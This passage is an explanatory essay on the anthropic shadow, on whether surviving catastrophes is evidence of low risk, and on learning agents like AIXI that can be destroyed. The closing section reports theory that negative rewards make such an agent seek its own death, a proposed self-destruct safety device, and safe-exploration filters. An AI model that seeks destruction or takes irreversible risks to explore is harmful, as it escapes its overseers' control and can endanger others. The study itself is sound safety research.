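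*Barking Dog* removes the effect of chance on how many people exist. Jacob flips a coin n times to measure its bias while his dog, Gemma, watches. Each time the coin lands heads, she barks with probability 1 − Q. She does not bark during any of the flips. Her silence corresponds to the absence of a fatal eruption, but barking would not change the number of people. This step is the most open to dispute, because it assumes that people should rely on known chances in the usual way even when the outcome affects the number of observers.

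*Ordinary Coin* removes the dog. If the coin landed heads k times, the probability that Gemma stayed silent was Q^k, whatever the coin's bias. So once Jacob has counted the heads, her silence gives him no further information about the bias, and he should estimate it from the frequency of heads. If each step is sound, Jill should estimate P the same way, and so should Jack.

### A net and a diet

Thomas argues that a comparison with a fishing net misleads people about the anthropic shadow. A fisher whose net lets short fish escape couldn't have caught a short fish, just as Jack couldn't have found a fatal eruption in his past. Thomas suspects that this resemblance, which makes the shadow look obvious, is the basic reason people think it matters.

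A catch of long fish is uninformative only if the holes in the net are also no evidence about the pond. We usually assume this without noticing, since people don't count the fish in a pond before choosing a net. Thomas imagines a fisher who knows that someone carefully designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The wide holes are then strong evidence that the pond has no short fish, even though the fisher still could not have caught one.

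Jack's situation is closer to this second version. Suppose every eruption is fatal, so that Q is zero. Once Jack knows he belongs to the nth generation, he learns nothing new from the lack of eruptions in the record. But the existence of an nth generation is evidence that eruptions are rare.

In the second analogy, David seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat Mediterranean food and observes that none of them has died of a heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the food from this, because he went looking for centenarians and could have found some even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten young people at random and all ten had reached 100, he would have had good evidence for the diet. Thomas says that neither version matches Jack's case exactly, so he relies on the calculation.

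### Corrected likelihoods for the two applied studies

The same reasoning changes both of the studies that had tried to correct for the shadow, and it makes their conclusions more reassuring.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made their correction by taking it as given that humans had become observers before going extinct. Thomas objects that reaching observerhood is itself evidence about the extinction rate μ, since a high rate makes it less likely. We also know something more specific, namely that humans have survived to the present and became observers by now. The likelihood of all this evidence is

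e^(−μt) × F(t)

where F(t) is the probability that humans would have become observers by time t if they survived that long. F(t) may be very small, but it does not depend on μ, so it cancels when we compare extinction rates. What remains is e^(−μt), the likelihood the team had used before correcting for selection. The bounds return to 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000 a year, whatever the right model of observerhood is.

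In the model in which observerhood takes a fixed 195,000 years, the missing evidence is human survival through those years. For an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the adjusted likelihood of about 0.6 leaves out this period. Humans would have had only about 3.4 chances in a billion of surviving it. Multiplying the two figures gives the likelihood for the whole record, about two in a billion.

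Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defended their bounds by arguing that observers could have appeared early. On this analysis they didn't need that argument, and Turchin's point that people who understand the anthropic shadow appeared only recently would not loosen the bounds even if such people could not have appeared sooner. Biology may have required the long wait, but scientists had to discover that. This requirement, together with the existence of human observers, implies that our ancestors survived for a long time, which is ordinary evidence of a low extinction rate.

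Tegmark and Bostrom had set aside Earth's survival and used only its late formation to estimate τ, the average time between catastrophes such as vacuum decay. Thomas puts the survival back in. Our region of space has lasted 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, so with τ in billions of years the likelihood is

e^(−13.7/τ)

multiplied by terms for Earth's formation and the evolution of observers, neither of which depends on τ. This likelihood falls to 5% when τ is about 4.5 billion years, whereas the original method put the 5% limit at 2.5 billion. At the 0.1% level, the limit moves from 1.1 billion years to about 2 billion. The corresponding ceiling on the annual risk from particle accelerators falls from one in a trillion to about half that.

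The disagreement is much greater for a rate of one sterilizing event every 10,000 years, which Tegmark and Bostrom thought survival alone could not rule out. Under the corrected likelihood, the probability of surviving 13.7 billion years at that rate would be below one in 10^594,000.

### Crisford's blue sky

Toby Crisford reached the central objection before Thomas did. In September 2019 he asked on the Effective Altruism Forum about the reasoning behind the bias that Ćirković and colleagues described, and in June 2022 he published a longer criticism there.

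Crisford imagines a planet where a certain kind of catastrophe never kills anyone, but each one has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. After a million years, inhabitants who still see a blue sky will on average have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. They could repeat the anthropic shadow argument almost word for word and conclude that they should raise their estimates of the rate.

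They would be wrong to do so. The rate affects the color of the sky only by affecting the number of catastrophes, and the inhabitants can read that number from the geological record. Once they know the number, the color gives them no more information about the rate. Crisford and Thomas explain the apparent paradox in the same way. A blue sky goes with a thin record, but it is also more probable when catastrophes are rare.

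If extinction differs from a green sky, it must be because nobody can observe having gone extinct. Crisford therefore considers the proposal that people should treat their own existence as guaranteed and learn nothing from it. He tests it with a game of Russian roulette that uses two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks a gun at random, pulls the trigger and survives. The player may then keep the gun or switch for the second round.

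A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while a player who plans to switch has about one chance in 1,000, because switching guarantees one shot from the dangerous gun. Anyone betting from outside would therefore back the player who keeps the gun. If survival carried no information, the player would have no reason to prefer either gun. This argument compares policies, so it doesn't depend on whether survivors should be surprised to be alive.

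Crisford found that he could defend the anthropic shadow only by making special assumptions about how many inhabited planets exist and which of their inhabitants a survivor should count as peers. When Thomas's paper appeared, Crisford recognized its main claim as the one he had been trying to make.

### The risk in year eleven

The historian in the thousand-world example can now estimate the risk instead of declaring the archive uninformative. The worlds began evenly divided between yearly risks of 1% and 20%, so the starting odds are 1:1. The chances of lasting ten years are 0.904 and 0.107, a likelihood ratio of about 8.4, so the historian is 89% likely to live in a low-risk world.

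To forecast year eleven, the historian weights each risk by its probability:

0.89 × 1% + 0.11 × 20% ≈ 3%

The same calculation works after any number of years.

| Years survived | Chance that the world is low-risk | Forecast risk for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 55% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 74% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 89% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 99% | 1.3% |

These forecasts are calibrated among the survivors. In year eleven, we should expect to lose four or five of the 452 remaining low-risk worlds and about 11 of the 54 high-risk ones. That is about 15 of the 506 surviving worlds, or 3%. A historian who refused to learn from survival would still forecast 10.5% and expect about 53 losses.

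Ćirković and colleagues proposed a similar simulation, with many worlds for each combination of frequency and deadliness, and predicted that the values among the survivors would be strongly biased. They are strongly biased here, since the low-risk share rises from 50% to 89%, but that shift is why survivors are right to lower their estimates.

Will Howard raised a practical objection in a forum discussion of Thomas's paper. In his game, someone repeatedly draws a ball from a jar and puts it back, and a red ball kills the player. After an unknown number of rounds, a surviving player must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of death. Every survivor has seen only green balls, so after enough rounds all of them will choose another draw, including those with dangerous jars. Howard took this to show that their beliefs had predictably misled them.

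He then wrote a simulation and changed his mind. Most of the players who survive many rounds have safe jars, and ordinary Bayesian updating already accounts for this. The same holds if we offer Howard's choice to the 506 historians. If they all accept the fixed 10% risk, we should expect to lose about 51 worlds, compared with 15 if they all carry on as before. The 54 high-risk worlds would do better with the fixed risk, but their historians can't tell that they live in one, and the longer their worlds survive, the more confident they will wrongly become that their risk is low.

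### What the reply leaves standing

The archive shows no terminal outcomes in ten years, an observed rate of zero, but the right forecast is 3%. Thomas agrees that a rate of zero is probably an underestimate. Zero is the lowest value a probability can take, so any error must be an underestimate. Similarly, a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row very probably has a low chance of landing heads, but a coin with a 0.3% chance of heads would produce such a run about one time in 20.

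In the discussion of Thomas's paper, the commenter trammell illustrated this point with weather. Someone who moves to a new town and has seen no rain should not put the chance of rain at zero, but should start with some estimate and lower it as the dry spell continues. Under the earlier assumption that every rate is equally likely at first, 110 dry days would lower the estimate to 1 in 112 a day. For an event that nobody could survive, 110 uneventful periods would lower the estimate to the same figure.

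How far to lower an estimate depends on where it started. The historian's 3% forecast depends on knowing that half of the worlds began with a low risk. If only ten of the 1,000 had, a historian whose world had survived ten years would have an 8% chance of being in one of them, and the forecast for year eleven would be about 19%. The historian cannot get that starting proportion from the archive. In real cases it has to come from physics, geology or other knowledge of the hazard.

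Survival is also much better evidence about one's own world than about worlds in general. In the same discussion, Scott Alexander asked how Thomas's argument could be consistent with the familiar point that Earth's habitability does not show that most planets are habitable. Trammell replied that Earth's long record would be a poor guide to other planets but gives us growing evidence that this one is hospitable. Similarly, a historian who assumed that the surviving worlds were typical of the original thousand would conclude that 89% of the original thousand had started with a low risk, when only half had.

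## How the answer depends on assumptions about observers

The historian in the thousand-world example treated ten years of survival as ordinary evidence. A critic could object that reasoning about one's own place among observers needs special rules, since nobody could have observed the alternative. Philosophers have proposed several such rules. The two best known imply that there is no anthropic shadow in simple cases, though they sometimes differ on how much survivors should learn.

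### A prison of unknown size

Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random draw from the observers in their world. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), they should also favor worlds in proportion to the number of observers in them. The group they imagine being drawn from is their *reference class*.

*How to Select Observers* (Garisto, 2020) uses prisons to compare ways of selecting an observer. In a variation on its example, a warden tosses a fair coin to decide whether to build a small cellblock with two cells or a large one with six. Each cell holds one prisoner, and you wake up in a dark cell. Under SSA, the chance that you are in the small block is 50%, because the coin was fair. Under SIA, it is 25%, because the large block has three times as many prisoners.

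You then find the number 2 on your door. A random prisoner has a 1/2 chance of being in cell 2 of the small block and a 1/6 chance of being in cell 2 of the large one, so the number triples the odds of the small block. The SSA answer rises to 75% and the SIA answer to 50%.

If the warden had built both blocks and put you in one of the eight cells at random, the answer would be 50% without any special assumption, because each block has one cell 2. Garisto shows that the answer is 75% only when a block is picked at random first, and then a prisoner is picked at random from that block.

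The SSA answer also depends on the reference class. Suppose the prison employs 94 guards whatever its size, and you count them among the people you might have been. Your probability of being the prisoner in cell 2 is then 1/96 with the small block and 1/100 with the large one. The SSA answer falls from 75% to 51%, while the SIA answer stays at 50%.

The *doomsday argument* applies SSA to human history. Suppose there will be either a billion or a trillion humans in all, with equal probability, and you learn that you are one of the first billion. Each place in that first billion is 1,000 times more probable if the total is a billion, so SSA gives odds of 1,000 to one that humanity will end early. SIA starts with odds of 1,000 to one in favor of the larger total, so the same evidence makes the odds even.

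### Surviving the Cold War

People sometimes say that the absence of a nuclear war is no evidence about how likely one was, because a war that killed everyone would have left no one to observe it. In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, Jessica Taylor checks this claim under both assumptions.

She imagines a universe with one inhabited world. Its "latent" nuclear risk is either high or low, and a cold war either happens or doesn't, with all four combinations equally likely. A cold war causes extinction with probability 99% if the latent risk is high and 10% if it is low. A billion people live before the time of the cold war, and another billion live after it unless everyone has died.

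| Latent risk | What happens | Total people | Starting probability under SSA | Starting probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Cold war, extinction | 1 billion | 24.75% | 14.33% |
| High | Cold war, survival | 2 billion | 0.25% | 0.29% |
| Low | Cold war, extinction | 1 billion | 2.50% | 1.45% |
| Low | Cold war, survival | 2 billion | 22.50% | 26.05% |
| High | No cold war | 2 billion | 25.00% | 28.94% |
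| Low | No cold war | 2 billion | 25.00% | 28.94% |

The chance of high latent risk starts at 50% under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and 43.6% under the self-indication assumption (SIA). It starts lower under SIA because high-risk worlds more often lose half their population.

If you learn that you live after a cold war, only the second and fourth rows remain possible. In both rows, half of all people live after the war, so this observation doesn't favor either one. The odds of high to low risk are 1 to 90 under both assumptions, so the chance of high latent risk drops to about 1.1%. Someone who believed survival carried no information would have left it at 50%.

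Taylor concludes that SSA and SIA can disagree only when the possibilities still consistent with the evidence have different total populations. In this case, extinction would have changed the population, but a survivor has already ruled it out. Other figures for the risks would change the 1.1%, but by the same amount under both assumptions.

Turchin objected in the discussion that this works only if risky worlds are not too common. He imagined one universe in which 99 of 100 planets have perished and another in which all 100 survive. If the two kinds of universe are equally common, a survivor is 100 times more likely to be in the safe one, but if dangerous universes outnumber safe ones by more than 100 to one, the survivor is probably in a dangerous one. That is correct, but conclusions drawn from any evidence depend on the starting odds in this way. In Taylor's example, someone who started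 with odds of 90 to one in favor of high latent risk would end up at even odds.

Taylor also reports a separate objection from Michael Vassar. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who would rebuild. If such wars were common, most people would live after at least one of them, and we should expect to find traces of a past war, but we find none.

### When the future is still uncertain

Unlike Taylor's survivors, real survivors don't know how many people will ever live, and the number still to come depends on the risk they are trying to estimate. Philip Trammell, who defended Thomas's paper in the forum discussion, worked through a case of this kind.

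He compares two initially equally likely yearly extinction risks, 1/2 and 1/10, in a world with one person alive each year. If the world can last at most two years, a person in year two knows the total population, and SSA and SIA both lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 5/14, or about 36%. If the world might last a third year, SIA still gives 36%, but SSA gives 40%. The difference comes from the doomsday argument, since SSA gives more weight to short histories, which are more likely when the risk is high.

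Trammell then simplified the case to two possibilities, a 50% risk or no risk, in a world that lasts at most two years. The chance that the world is dangerous is 50% under SIA and 60% under SSA in year one, and 33% under both in year two. Survival therefore lowers this chance more under SSA than under SIA, because it also removes SSA's reason to expect a short history.

Another contributor pointed out that SSA and SIA give different answers again if there is more than one planet. If Trammell's original two-year example has two planets with the same unknown risk, a person in year two doesn't know whether the other planet survived, so the total population is again uncertain. The chance of the higher risk is then 38.5% under SSA and 35.7% under SIA. With a very large number of planets, the SSA figure approaches 41%, still well below 50%.

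Even this gap almost disappears if a large universe contains a known mixture of dangerous and safe planets, because the fate of one planet is then little evidence about the total population. The thousand worlds are such a mixture, so the historian's forecast of a 3% risk in year eleven is the same under SSA and SIA.

Thomas relies instead on the rule that people should trust known chances as usual, even when the outcome affects how many observers there are. He acknowledges a reason to doubt this rule, but does not think it is a good one.

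SSA breaks this rule. Suppose a person in year one knows that the world has a 50% chance of ending that year and will otherwise last one more year. Under SSA, the person should put the chance of the world ending that year at 2/3, because they are certain to be in year one if it ends then and only 50% likely to be if it continues. Under SIA, someone who knows that it is year one should put the chance at 50%. A supporter of SSA could therefore reject Thomas's premise. But rejecting it would not bring back the anthropic shadow, because Trammell's survivors also lower their estimates under SSA.

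### Who counts as a peer

Trammell also described the rule someone would need in order to learn nothing from survival. A date would be chosen at random, and then a world with someone alive on that date, without favoring worlds that were more likely to last. This amounts to SSA with a reference class limited to people at one's own stage of history.

With many planets, some people reach year two whether the risk is high or low, and everyone in this narrow class observes that it is year two. The observation is certain under both hypotheses, so the chance of the higher risk stays at 50%. With only one planet, the class is empty if that planet is destroyed. SSA considers only worlds where the class has members, so the chance of the higher risk returns to 36%.

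Crisford had considered such a defense in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. After reading it, Scott Alexander suggested that the shadow might be about as strange as other anthropic paradoxes, since there are probably many planets and every theory in this area has odd consequences. Trammell replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had argued for the principle this view would require, and he guessed that most people would find its implications stranger than those of SSA or SIA. Ćirković and colleagues did not argue for that principle in their 2010 paper.

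Turchin proposed limiting the reference class to people who think about anthropic reasoning, most of whom took up the subject in the 1990s or later, after the Cold War had ended. In Taylor's single world, this makes no difference, and the chance of high latent risk is still 1.1%. But the choice matters if a great many worlds all share the same latent risk. If the class includes everyone, surviving the Cold War then lowers the chance of high risk to about 2%. If it includes only recent anthropic thinkers, the chance stays at 50%, so survival is no evidence about the level of risk.

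Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, offer a way to limit this freedom. They imagine Alice, who was born in Wales, has spent her life in a jail cell and doesn't know how many people live in any country. If she starts by treating every split of population between Wales and the United States as equally likely, her birthplace raises the probability that Wales has more people from 50% to 75%. Adding the rest of Britain and North America to her reference class changes the formula but not this conclusion, as long as she asks about proportions instead of absolute numbers.

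A reference class that is too small changes the conclusion. To learn what fraction of British people are Welsh, Alice has to count at least all British people as possible selves. Similarly, a class containing only people in year two is too small to estimate how many people survive to year two.

### Whether existing is evidence

Alexander's question about habitable planets raises a further problem. Nobody is surprised to live on a planet that can support life, however rare such planets are. The same reasoning might seem to explain away the Earth's long survival.

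Crisford points out that this kind of explanation works only if a large number of worlds exist. If the universe had contained only one planet, its habitability would have been surprising. *Nuclear fine tuning how many worlds have been destroyed* assumes that there are many Earths and argues that a significant percentage of them have suffered a global nuclear catastrophe. It argues that the existence of these destroyed Earths weakens the inference from our survival to nuclear stability.

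If there were many Earths, it would be unsurprising that somebody survived the Cold War. But we know more specifically that we live after it, and few people would if most Earths had been destroyed. So the chance of high risk falls to 2% in the many-worlds version of Taylor's example, almost as low as with one world. If the Earths differ in their risks, survivors are also concentrated on the safer ones. Other worlds remove the evidence only if we reduce it to the fact that somebody survived somewhere.

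Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, describes two positions on whether the existence of observers is evidence. One takes their existence as a starting condition, so it can't count for or against any theory. The other treats it as part of the data, so a theory loses credibility if it makes observers extremely unlikely. Baxter argues for the second because selection explains why nobody sees a lifeless universe but not why observers exist at all.

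Baxter assumes the second position and argues that if life is very rare among possible histories, its existence supports theories in which many histories are real, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Baxter acknowledges that the argument fails for anyone who takes the first position, so it does more to clarify the choice between the two positions than to settle it.

Brewer and colleagues also count existence as evidence, but on their method it is weak evidence. They ask how probable it is, under each hypothesis, both that someone with exactly Alice's memories exists and that Alice is the one selected from all observers. With M observers, the first probability is proportional to M and the second is 1/M, so the size of the population cancels. What remains is the chance that there are any observers at all. If observers arise independently on each of n suitable planets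 with probability x, that chance is

1 − (1 − x)^n

With a million planets, Alice's existence is strong evidence against values of x far below one in a million, but it barely helps her distinguish one in 1,000 from one in two. If she had used only the fact that someone with her memories exists, she could have become 99.9% sure, from inside her cell, that life arises on more than one planet in 1,000.

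For a terminal risk, the number of worlds therefore affects which evidence counts against a high risk. If ours is the only world, a high risk would probably have left nobody alive today, so anyone's being alive is evidence against it. In a vast universe, someone would be alive today at almost any level of risk. The evidence then comes from how late in history we live, since a high risk would leave only a small fraction of all observers living so late. Brewer and colleagues also keep a mild form of the doomsday argument, whereas Garisto finds no doomsday effect without assumptions he calls "somewhat unreasonable."

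### What someone would have decided beforehand

On LessWrong, Christopher King asks what policy a person would choose before the danger begins, setting aside the question of how to sample observers.

In his example, someone will watch a series of coin flips. The coin is either fair or always shows zero, with equal probability, and if it shows a one the person dies. Before each flip the person states a probability p that it will show a one. A friend then receives a reward of

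1,000 × [1 − (p − x)²]

where x is the result, zero or one. The friend is paid even if the person dies, and the reward is highest on average when p is accurate.

Suppose the coin has shown seven zeros. Someone planning for this moment in advance would do best to put the chance that the next flip is fatal at 1/258, or about 0.4%, because the game reaches an eighth flip with a harmless coin half the time and with a fair coin only one time in 256. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A believer in the anthropic shadow would say instead that survival is no evidence about the coin, so the coin still has a 50% chance of being fair and the next flip a 25% chance of being fatal. But planning to say 25% would lose the friend about 30 points on average, so a believer in the shadow would want their future self to ignore the shadow.

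King generalizes this with a thought experiment in which people who die continue to exist as ghosts but can never do anything again. Everything else in the world would happen just as before, so the best policy would be the same. But no observer would be missing, so there would be no shadow. He concludes that a good policy cannot depend on whether death ends the observer or only the observer's influence.

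The argument applies most clearly to people who existed before the danger did. King concedes that, strictly speaking, he couldn't have chosen a policy for the Cold War, because it started before he was born. He also concedes that his reasoning does not show the doomsday argument to be inconsistent. To extend the result to those cases, one has to imagine choosing a policy before knowing when, or whether, one would live.

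He applies the same reasoning to a puzzle about the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose accidents keep preventing the collider from running. Should people eventually conclude that running it would destroy the world, and that they remember only failures because nobody survived a success?

King answers that no number of failures would show this. Suppose unrelated accidents stop 10% of attempts, and three attempts in a row have failed. If collisions were fatal, every survivor would remember three failures, compared with one in 1,000 if collisions were harmless. But if collisions were fatal, only one world in 1,000 would have survived three attempts. The probability of being alive and remembering three failures is 0.001 either way, so the failures are no evidence of danger. Thomas found the same cancellation for eruptions.

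A very long run of failures would still need explaining. King calls any mechanism that keeps preventing disaster an "anthropic angel". It could be mundane, such as a cleaning company that keeps breaking the equipment. As failures accumulate, it becomes more credible that such a mechanism exists and that it will stop the next attempt too. The failures would be evidence that the collider was dangerous only if their cause was connected to the danger, for example if a well-informed saboteur were trying to save the world.

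### Predicting the future from the shadow

Some writers have used the argument to predict future events. In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, Karlin applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He argues that if AGI is near, dangerous and hard to make safe, we should take seriously the possibility of a catastrophe before the early 2030s that delays it without killing everyone. The two main candidates he suggests are a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which could wreck the production of advanced chips, and an act of bioterrorism linked to AI, which could make the technology taboo.

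Karlin's argument relies on a version of SSA that samples moments of experience instead of whole lives. Worlds that avoid extinction contain vastly more of these moments, including memories and simulations of their own past. Karlin infers that our present moment probably belongs to one of those worlds, and that something must therefore stop dangerous AI from arriving too soon.

The prediction requires the surviving worlds to contain many copies of our own era that feel the same from the inside, and those copies must count as our peers. A long future alone does not favor the worlds that survive. Under ordinary SSA, finding ourselves so early in history would be evidence for a short future, as in the doomsday argument. Once we know the date, giving more weight to populous worlds cancels that effect but does not favor a long future, just as the number on the cell door brought the SIA answer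 back to 50%.

Even then, survival would not require a disaster. Karlin acknowledges that the sampling assumption may be false, that AGI may be safe without special effort or many decades away, and that waiting could be more dangerous than going ahead.

The length of the delay is also a problem. Karlin guesses that a conventional war would set AGI back by perhaps five years, and a nuclear war by several decades. A commenter replied that a world delayed by war would have to hold many more observers after the war than before it, and that this would take about 1,000 years at roughly our present level of civilization. Another compared the idea to believing that a psychic power granted by God protects humanity from extinction. Nothing in the reasoning causes a war to become more likely, so the chance of one over Taiwan still has to be estimated from politics and military strength.

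## Learning agents that can be destroyed

The historian in the thousand-world example only had to form a belief. A learning agent also has to act, and its actions affect how much danger it faces and what data it collects. This raises the second of the three questions about a clean record, whether a learning procedure corrects its own mistakes. An agent can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still have no way to discover that it has underestimated a fatal risk.

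### Growing confidence in a risky world

Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses about its environment. In a risky environment, each step kills the agent with probability p. In a safe one, no step ever does. Surviving a step has probability 1 − p under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so after n survived steps

odds of risky to safe = starting odds × (1 − p)^n

Survivors in both kinds of environment see the same thing, so each survived step multiplies the odds by 1 − p whichever hypothesis is true. The table applies this to 1,000 agents, half of which face a 1% risk per step while the rest face none. Like the historian, the agents know these starting proportions but not which kind of environment they are in.

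| Steps survived | Survivors in risky environments | Survivors in safe environments | Each survivor's probability of being in a risky one | Each survivor's estimate of the next step's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 183 | 500 | 27% | 0.27% |
| 300 | 25 | 500 | 4.7% | 0.047% |
| 500 | 3 | 500 | 0.65% | 0.0065% |

These beliefs are calibrated because the agents began with the right odds, as Thomas's cancellation implies. After 300 steps, 25 of the 525 survivors are in risky environments, and all 525 put the chance of this at 4.7%. But those 25 estimate the next step's risk at less than a twentieth of its true value. Someone who misjudges a coin after a lucky run can expect later flips to correct the error, but the only event that would raise these agents' estimate is their own death. The survivors become more accurate as a group because the mistaken ones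 die.

### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a more general result about AIXI, an idealized learner that Hutter devised. At each step AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards for less, and then receives a percept made up of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses include every environment that a computer program could simulate, and it gives each one a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it to study what a very capable learner would do.

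AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Some programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so AIXI has to keep them among its hypotheses. Martin and his coauthors interpret the shortfall as the chance of death:

chance of death at this step = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible percepts)

For example, if a hypothesis gives one percept a probability of 60% and the only other percept 30%, there is a 10% chance that no percept arrives. AIXI chooses each action in response to the latest percept, so without one it can never act again.

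"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that AIXI behaves exactly as if death were a state that it could never leave and in which every reward was zero. Expected reward is the sum of each possible reward multiplied by its probability. The missing probability that represents death adds nothing to this sum, and neither does a reward of zero, so nobody has to program in a value for death.

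This has an odd consequence. Adding the same amount to every reward normally makes no difference to what an agent of this kind does. Here it can, because the value of death stays at zero. An example in Wyeth and Hutter (2025), *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, shows how. One action always pays 1 and is safe. The other pays 2, but half the time it ends the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4, the third for 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is then worth 1, and always choosing the dangerous one is worth

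2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes the reward −2 for the safe action and −1 for the dangerous one. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the dangerous policy −1/3, so the agent switches to the dangerous action, partly because a quick death spares it further negative rewards. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if rewards are never negative and seek it if they are always negative. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to be a threat, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

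Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability has to mean death. It could equally mean that some of AIXI's hypotheses have stopped making predictions, a sign of ignorance. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the real chance of dying. AIXI also has no hypothesis in which it runs on a computer inside its own environment. In a separate paper, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), they try to prove that AIXI fails in several ways as a model of an agent that is part of its world. These objections limit what we can conclude from the theorems about real machines, but they don't affect the rule that each survived risk multiplies the odds by 1 − p.

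### What AIXI learns by surviving

Every risky environment has a safe twin that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent. Dividing the risky environment's percept probabilities by their sum gives the twin's. In the earlier example, 60% and 30% become 66.7% and 33.3%. Each time AIXI survives a step with a 10% risk of death, the odds it assigns to the true environment against its safe twin fall by a tenth.

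Martin and colleagues prove that these odds never rise. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, given the actions it actually takes, approaches zero even in a risky environment. They add up the expected squared differences between AIXI's predictions and the twin's over all future steps, and show that the total is at most

ln 2 × (length in bits of the shortest program for the twin)

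For a twin with a 1,000-bit program, this limit is about 693. An infinite sum can stay below a fixed limit only if its terms shrink to zero, so AIXI's predictions converge to those of the safe twin.

AIXI has no chance of living forever under a false belief. A constant risk of 1% per step would eventually kill any agent. An agent has some chance of surviving forever only if its risks shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, and in that case an estimate approaching zero is correct in the long run. The false confidence is a problem over finite periods, such as the 300 steps in the table.

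The theorem also covers only the actions AIXI takes. In an example from the same paper, AIXI can either stay on a safe path or jump off a cliff to certain death. If it believes that the jump is probably fatal, it never jumps. It stays on the safe path and becomes sure that it will survive. But it learns nothing about the cliff, because it would see the same percepts on the path whether the cliff was deadly or harmless.

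Only an agent that takes risks and survives becomes sure that it is safe. Suppose a jump from a dangerous cliff would kill the agent half the time, and a jump from a safe one never would. Surviving ten jumps would divide the agent's odds that the cliff is dangerous by 1,024, while an agent that stayed on the path would remain as wary as before. Among survivors, those that have taken the greatest risks therefore gain confidence fastest.

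### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

AIXI avoids the cliff only if its starting beliefs make the jump look bad. A designer might prefer a guarantee that holds in any environment, such as *asymptotic optimality*. Asymptotic optimality requires that, in every computable environment, the agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best achievable from its current position. This standard is lenient in that an agent in an inescapable trap meets it automatically.

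Even so, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that any agent with this guarantee will end up either destroyed or incapacitated. Suppose an agent pulls a lever 12 times and then never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the 13th pull and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's history would be the same in that environment, so it would never pull the lever a 13th time and would miss the maximum reward forever, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore pull the lever a 13th time.

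The same argument applies to any number of pulls, and to any computable sequence of actions in place of the lever. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore tries everything infinitely often, as long as the opportunities keep coming. If one of the things it tries has a probability of at least ε of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)^n

which approaches zero. Even if ε is only 0.1%, the agent has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 attempts.

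The agent can escape destruction only if it eventually stops encountering recognizable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and his coauthors call such an agent incapacitated. They note that psychiatric hospitals recognize even a pen as a means of self-destruction, and argue that a real-world agent could lose all such means only by losing much of its ability to act. They accept that the label would not suit a program that only plays chess, which never had any means of destroying itself.

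The proof assumes that the real environment never offers rewards that stay close to the maximum forever, since an agent that found such rewards could stop exploring. The proof does not need this assumption for three known designs that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, because they try everything regardless. One of them, Thompson sampling, repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true.

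One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to make the jump.

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it may decide to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 0 before some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes and a 25% chance that it has already passed. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward drops below 1%. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the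 agent stops trying. It may miss a permanent improvement, but it does not have to try every action that might destroy it.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) describes a simulated point that learns by trial and error to reach a goal while avoiding an expanding trap. The researchers never reset it after a mistake. It became permanently stuck in 63% of cases at one hazard setting and 85% at a higher one. With a filter that blocked irreversible moves, these figures fell to zero and 21%. A second filter steered the point back toward the goal whenever it drifted, but this was not an adequate substitute because routes that looked promising often ran through the trap. The first filter required a model of which moves were reversible, and an agent cannot safely gain that kind of knowledge by trial and error.

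### Gambling with a budget

An agent can avoid ruin more easily if it can foresee it. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) studies an agent that starts with a budget and must stop when it runs out. In an ordinary bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payoffs and can safely test them all early on. In the survival version, those tests can use up the budget and end the game. The researchers had medical trials in mind, where an ethics committee might set a limit on harm before the trial begins.

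Suppose each play wins 1, loses 1 or changes nothing. If a machine wins more often than it loses, a player who always uses it and starts with a budget of B is eventually ruined with probability

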